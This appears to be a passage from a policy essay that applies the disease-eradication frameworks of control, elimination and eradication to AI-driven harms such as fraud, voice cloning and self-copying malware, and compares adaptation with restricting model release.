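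Victim surveys have to be large to detect a gradual change. In surveys the size of Gallup's, about 5,200 people, a fall in the share of victims from 6% to 5.5% could easily be due to chance. Each survey would need nearly 50,000 people to detect a fall from 6% to 5.7%. The surveys also have to ask the same questions every time, including in years when the subject is out of the news.

To help find out why a harm is declining, researchers can put some test accounts behind a filter and leave others unfiltered. If scam messages decline only in the filtered accounts, the filter is probably responsible. If they decline in both groups, criminals are probably sending fewer messages or have moved to another channel. Researchers can check for a move by running test accounts on other channels too.

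## Eradicating a persistent harm or managing it

Good measurements can show whether a harm is falling, but a government still has to decide how far to push it down. It could try to end voice-clone fraud altogether, for example, or keep losses below some level for as long as the technology exists. Public health officials have faced this choice for more than a century. Dowdle, in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, sets out the goals that specialists distinguished at a workshop in 1997:

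- Control means reducing a disease to a locally acceptable level. The work has to continue to keep it there, as with diarrhoeal diseases.
- Elimination means reducing new cases to zero in one region. The work still has to continue, because the disease can come back, as measles can.
- Eradication means reducing new cases to zero everywhere, permanently, so that the work can stop, as with smallpox.

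Control, elimination and eradication all require deliberate effort, unlike burnout. Dowdle notes that control and elimination also make sense for noninfectious diseases, so the terms can reasonably be extended to fraud.

A country can eliminate a disease without getting rid of its cause. The bacteria that cause tetanus live in soil, but vaccinating mothers can end tetanus in newborn babies. Even smallpox is not strictly extinct, since laboratories still hold the virus. In principle, a country could likewise end a harm that people do with an AI model while copies of the model survive.

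Dowdle lists three main signs that a disease can be eradicated: health workers have a tool that stops it from spreading, they have a practical test that finds every infection that could spread, and the disease depends on humans to survive, with no reservoir in other animals or the environment that health workers can't reach. Eradication also needs political support that lasts until the final case. In 1993 an international task force considered more than 80 infectious diseases and judged only six of them eradicable.

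### Smallpox and malaria

Smallpox met all the conditions for eradication. According to *Use of ‘eradication’ in HIV cure-related research*, the vaccine gave lifelong immunity, no animal carried the virus, and the symptoms were obvious enough for health workers to find cases efficiently. Governments also badly wanted to eradicate it. The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), first called for eradication in 1959, and the last natural case occurred in 1977, according to *Challenges to global measles eradication*.

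The Assembly had set the same goal for malaria in 1955. Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso (2011), in *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*, explain why it failed. The campaign relied on spraying the inside walls of houses with DDT, an insecticide that kept killing mosquitoes for six months or more. In early trials, malaria did not always return when the spraying stopped. But mosquitoes resistant to DDT had appeared in Greece by 1951, and supporters of the campaign took this as a reason to hurry before their most effective tool stopped working.

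The tool was weaker than they thought. *A Research Agenda to Underpin Malaria Eradication* points out that some mosquitoes feed outdoors, where spray on a bedroom wall can't reach them. Some malaria parasites also hide in the human liver and cause a relapse months or years later. There was no safe drug to give whole populations to clear these parasites, so people who felt well were a reservoir of infection.

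Nobody knew how to find the last cases either. WHO's experts advised searching harder as cases became rarer, but campaign managers wanted a number. The experts gave them a limit of 0.5 cases per 1,000 people a year, later lowered to 0.1, and managers treated it as permission to move to the next phase. In Sri Lanka, which had been a model for the campaign, the surveillance system did not respond to four years of worsening figures before a major epidemic in 1968 and 1969.

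Money ran short as well. The United States, which had supplied more than 85% of WHO's special malaria fund, stopped contributing in 1963. In 1969 the Assembly accepted that many countries would have to go back to controlling malaria.

*The Global Health System* credits the malaria eradication campaign with considerable success in 25 countries, mostly islands and relatively rich nations, though the campaign left out much of sub-Saharan Africa from the start. But the campaign also discouraged older measures, such as draining marshes, and when it failed, UNICEF and other major supporters withdrew from malaria work. Severe epidemics followed in the 1970s, in India and Turkey among other places. An economic crisis and rising insecticide prices were partly to blame, but a failed attempt at eradication can evidently leave control weaker than before.

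The smallpox programme learned from this. It gave countries principles to adapt instead of a fixed plan, kept doing research, and investigated clusters of cases before single ones.

### Why people stop protecting themselves

People have less reason to take even a good vaccine as the disease disappears. *Disease Eradication* (Geoffard and Philipson, 1995) compares private and public vaccination, and *Economic Epidemiology and Infectious Diseases* (Philipson, 1999) gives a general version of the argument.

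Suppose vaccinating a child costs $20 in money and trouble, and catching the disease would cost the family $1,000. Parents who think only of their own child will vaccinate if the chance of infection is above 2%. As vaccination spreads, the chance falls below 2% and these parents stop. Unvaccinated babies then add to the susceptible group, and if R0 is above 1, the disease eventually returns.

Halving the price lowers the cutoff to 1%, not to zero. Competition among vaccine makers doesn't solve this, and a monopolist has a further reason to keep prices high, because eradication would destroy its market. Requiring some people to be vaccinated makes everyone else safer, which gives them less reason to get vaccinated. The people who would gain most from eradication are not yet born and can't pay for it.

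Some evidence suggests that parents behave this way. Philipson (1996), in *Private Vaccination and Public Health*, used American survey data from 1984 to 1990 and found that children had their first measles vaccination earlier in states with more measles. Governments overcame this problem with smallpox, but only by continuing to pay for vaccination and search for outbreaks after most families had stopped worrying.

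How fast a harm returns depends on how long protection lasts. In the running example with an R0 of 2.5, R is 1 when 60% of people are immune. If everyone stopped vaccinating and people lived 80 years, R would rise to only about 1.2 after ten years. If the harm were a false story that victims pass on, and learned resistance halved every two months, R would reach 1.75 in two months.

Companies face a similar calculation. A bank that covers its customers' fraud losses will spend more on prevention until another dollar spent prevents less than a dollar of losses, which will usually happen well before fraud reaches zero. A firm that sells call blocking would lose its business if unwanted calls ended.

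### The conditions applied to AI-driven harms

None of the four harms in the table meets every condition for eradication.

| | Tool that stops it | Detectable cases | Reservoir | Lasting support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | None; filters and payment holds reduce it | Most victims tell no authority | Anyone willing to commit fraud | Broad, but easily diverted |
| Cloned-voice calls | Calling back, if people do it | Victims may never learn that the voice was fake | Cloning software on private computers | Strongest after a shocking case |
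| Abusive image tools | Closing a hosted service | Websites are visible, private use is not | Downloaded models | Strong in the EU at present |
| Self-copying malware | A patch, for one flaw | Infected machines often show up in network records | Unpatched devices and stored copies | Strongest after a large outbreak |

Fraud is the furthest from eradication. Criminals who lose one method can switch to another, whereas the smallpox virus can't deliberately change to get around a vaccine, so the same vaccine works from one case to the next. Fraud also has no single cause that could be confined to a laboratory, since anyone can take it up.

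Ending voice cloning would not end impersonation scams by phone, because a caller can pretend to be a police officer or a lawyer in an ordinary voice. Cloned-voice calls also have no visible sign, like the smallpox rash, to reveal every case.

Much of the difficulty in curbing abusive image tools is getting people to use methods that already exist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes the science in this area as comparatively mature. The main obstacles it identifies are setting common standards, getting methods adopted, and building safeguards that users can't easily remove. Better adoption would help with new models and public websites, but it would not affect someone who already has an unrestricted model at home.

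Malware is the AI-driven harm most like an infectious disease. A patch works on an ordinary worm much as the vaccine did on smallpox, but an adaptive AI worm is more like malaria, whose mosquito carriers became resistant to the main insecticide used against them. Dowdle allows that a disease with a reservoir can still be eradicated if people can target the reservoir. A worm's reservoir includes infected devices and stored copies. Internet providers could isolate the infected devices, but they can't find a copy on a disconnected drive.

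### Eliminating one service, payment route or flaw

Elimination can work where one organisation controls what has to be removed. A company can switch off a feature of its hosted AI service for every user. A payment company can close one payment route to criminals, as PayPal did with sellers of DDoS attacks. A manufacturer that updates its devices automatically can remove one flaw from nearly all of them, then scan for the devices that still have it.

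These goals have an advantage over "ending fraud" because someone can check whether they have been met. Once met, they need upkeep, because an engineer might restore the feature by accident or a seller might open a new account under another name.

The last few cases are likely to be the hardest to eliminate. *Towards the endgame and beyond* warns that a disease often survives longest among the people who are hardest to reach, and that surveillance that was good enough earlier may miss it when it is rare. The equivalent for a software flaw might be a few thousand old devices whose manufacturer has gone out of business. An official who saw no new infections for a month could easily end the effort too soon.

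Closing a route can also prevent less harm than it seems to. Suppose that criminals collect $500 million a year through one kind of payment. If they move 80% of this to other routes after it is closed, the closure prevents only $100 million of losses a year. The closure may still be worthwhile, but an official who measured only the closed route would report a saving of $500 million.

### What an eradication attempt is worth

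Suppose a harm costs $10 billion a year and will continue forever. Economists usually count a future loss as smaller than the same loss today. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the harm is equivalent to a single loss today of $10 billion/0.03, or about $333 billion, although it would never look like a disaster in any one year.

Suppose also that control costs $2 billion a year and removes 60% of the harm. It prevents $6 billion of harm a year, three times its cost, so it is clearly worth buying. Society still bears $4 billion a year in remaining harm and $2 billion for control, which total $6 billion a year, or $200 billion over all future years.

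Successful eradication would save this $200 billion, so an attempt with a 10% chance of success is worth at most $20 billion. The 10% figure is invented, but a much higher chance would be hard to defend for a harm that doesn't meet most of the conditions. The table shows how the value changes with other assumptions.

| Assumption | Value of an attempt with a 10% chance of success |
|---|---|
| Success comes at once and lasts | $20 billion |
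| Success takes ten years | $15 billion |
| Success comes at once, but each year there is a 5% chance that a stored copy restarts the harm | $7.5 billion |
| Success takes ten years, followed by the same risk of a restart | $5.6 billion |
| Success comes at once and lasts, but control would have removed 90% of the harm for the same price | $10 billion |

Better control therefore makes eradication less valuable, because less harm remains to end. The discount rate matters just as much. The original attempt would be worth $60 billion at a rate of 1%, but only $12 billion at 5%. Dowdle reports that the workshop could not settle whether or how to discount the effects of eradication, which may benefit people centuries from now.

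*Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication* notes that the first years of an eradication programme generally cost far more than routine control. If the attempt in the example cost $5 billion a year for five years, the total in today's money would be about $23 billion, more than the attempt could be worth. An attempt that interrupted control would be even harder to justify, because five years without control would alone lose about $18 billion, nearly the whole value of the attempt.

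*Optimal Disease Eradication* (Hoel and Barrett, 2004) presents a model in which, if eradication is feasible, the best policy is either a low rate of vaccination or eradication, and never a high rate forever. A government that pays for very high coverage every year may do better to pay a little more until the disease is eradicated and then stop. But eradication does not seem feasible for most AI-driven harms, so a high level of control may be the best policy available.

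The $10 billion should also include what people give up to avoid the harm. Philipson compares a disease to a tax, which costs people more than the government collects if they go to great trouble to avoid it. Similarly, fraud does more harm than the theft itself if patients trying to avoid it miss calls from their doctors.

### Adapting to AI or restricting it

If a harm can't be eradicated, people can still try to limit the damage it does. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as anything that reduces the damage from an AI capability without changing who has that capability. It divides adaptation into avoiding harmful use, defending against it when it happens, and repairing the damage afterwards. For scam calls that use a cloned voice, a government could make it harder to open a bank account for stolen money, teach people to ring back,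 and have banks refund the victims.

Their main argument for adaptation is that restrictions become harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI model, cost an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Restrictions also block good uses, since a model barred from discussing viruses is less useful to medical students.

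Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a government may be able to keep track of the few organisations that can build the most advanced model at any time. It will find it much harder to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a beginner attack a power grid, out of reach for good, because that ability keeps getting cheaper. Toner would treat the time before the ability becomes widely available as an "adaptation buffer" for strengthening defences, and would support limited restrictions to lengthen it.

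The buffer may be short. The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. A few months is enough time to write a patch but, as Conficker showed, not to get everyone to install it.

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan defend a similar view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. They point out that people dealt with computer worms by improving software, patching it faster and paying researchers to report flaws, rather than by restricting access to computers. For years, security experts have also used freely available tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a ban on dangerous models would need ever more intrusive enforcement, and that a single breakthrough in cheap training could defeat it.

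The history of computer worms only partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan, since some infections lasted for years on neglected machines. They accept that schools, hospitals and small government agencies are poorly defended now, and that governments have neglected this work because it needs many agencies to cooperate and pay for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts uneven and largely untested.

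Other researchers would restrict the release of some models because they consider certain harms too large to tolerate. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would keep less capable models open but withhold the weights of the most capable tier, since the developer loses control of every downloaded copy. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the UN Security Council to support a ban on AI bioweapons (Stanciuc, 2026). *Small models, big threats* (2026) observes that using AI to design and release a biological weapon could be much easier than defending against it by making a vaccine and getting it to a whole population.

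The calculation above doesn't capture this difference. A 1% chance each year of a $1 trillion catastrophe also costs $10 billion a year on average. A government can manage fraud by counting cases and correcting its mistakes. But there is an 82% chance that the catastrophe won't happen in 20 years, so two decades without one would be weak evidence that the defences work, and society might not recover from the first failure.

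*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, and sorts models into three zones. Developers may publish the weights of a green model, should limit or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. Developers have to judge a model by what a skilled attacker could make it do after removing its safeguards.

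The boundary depends partly on how much harm society can absorb, so better defences would allow the release of more capable models. That is sensible for a single country, but anyone in the world can download published weights, so a developer would have to consider the least prepared countries too. Tse and colleagues also warn that several releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if each one looks acceptable.

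Supporters of adaptation mostly agree that some restrictions should stay. Bernardi and colleagues worry that readers will take their argument as a reason to neglect restrictions, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says preparation must reinforce AI governance, not replace it. The main disagreement is over how long a restriction can hold and how much it would limit freedom and useful research. The tools for fraud and fake nudes are already widespread, so restrictions on new models can't prevent all of the harm. For biological weapons, even a year's delay could be valuable.

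### What permanent management requires

Managing a harm can turn into ignoring it. In a 2022 Nature article, Aris Katzourakis, who studies the evolution of viruses, complained that people were using the word "endemic" to suggest that COVID-19 would become harmless. An endemic disease can be stable and still kill many people. Malaria is endemic in many countries and killed more than 600,000 people in 2020. Fraud could likewise settle at a rate that ruins thousands of families every year.

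The malaria specialist Mark Boyd wrote in 1939 that "malaria control should not be a campaign, it should be a policy". For AI-driven harms, such a policy would start with regular measurement. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes also measuring how well a society could cope with harms. For instance, officials might count how many hospitals can work without their computers for a day, as well as how many have been attacked.

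The funding also has to be permanent. A levy on banks, phone companies and large online platforms would be steadier than an annual grant, because it would not depend on a single donor or on alarm over one bad year. But if the levy rose and fell with losses, a programme that reduced losses would also reduce its own funding.

Someone also has to be liable for the harm, as British banks now are for many fraudulent payments. Lawmakers could extend this liability to the phone companies and platforms that carry the fraud. But a company that pays for every fraud it misses, and nothing for turning away honest customers, will block too many of them. It should have to compensate those customers, or at least answer their complaints quickly.

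Finally, the policy needs a trigger for emergency action. Suppose a type of attack normally causes 1,000 cases a week. If cases were independent, chance alone would usually move the count by about 30 either way, so officials might act when it passes 1,100. Real attacks come in campaigns and vary more, so officials would have to set the limit from past records. They should also compare each week's count with a fixed baseline. If cases grew by 2% a week, they would pass 1,100 in five weeks without ever setting off an alarm that required a 10% jump in a single week.

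The trigger should come with measures that officials can use at once, such as longer payment holds or the isolation of infected devices, and a date when they end unless lawmakers renew them. Officials should practise using the measures in quiet years. In Sri Lanka, malaria figures had been getting worse for four years, and the people in charge of the system did not act on them.
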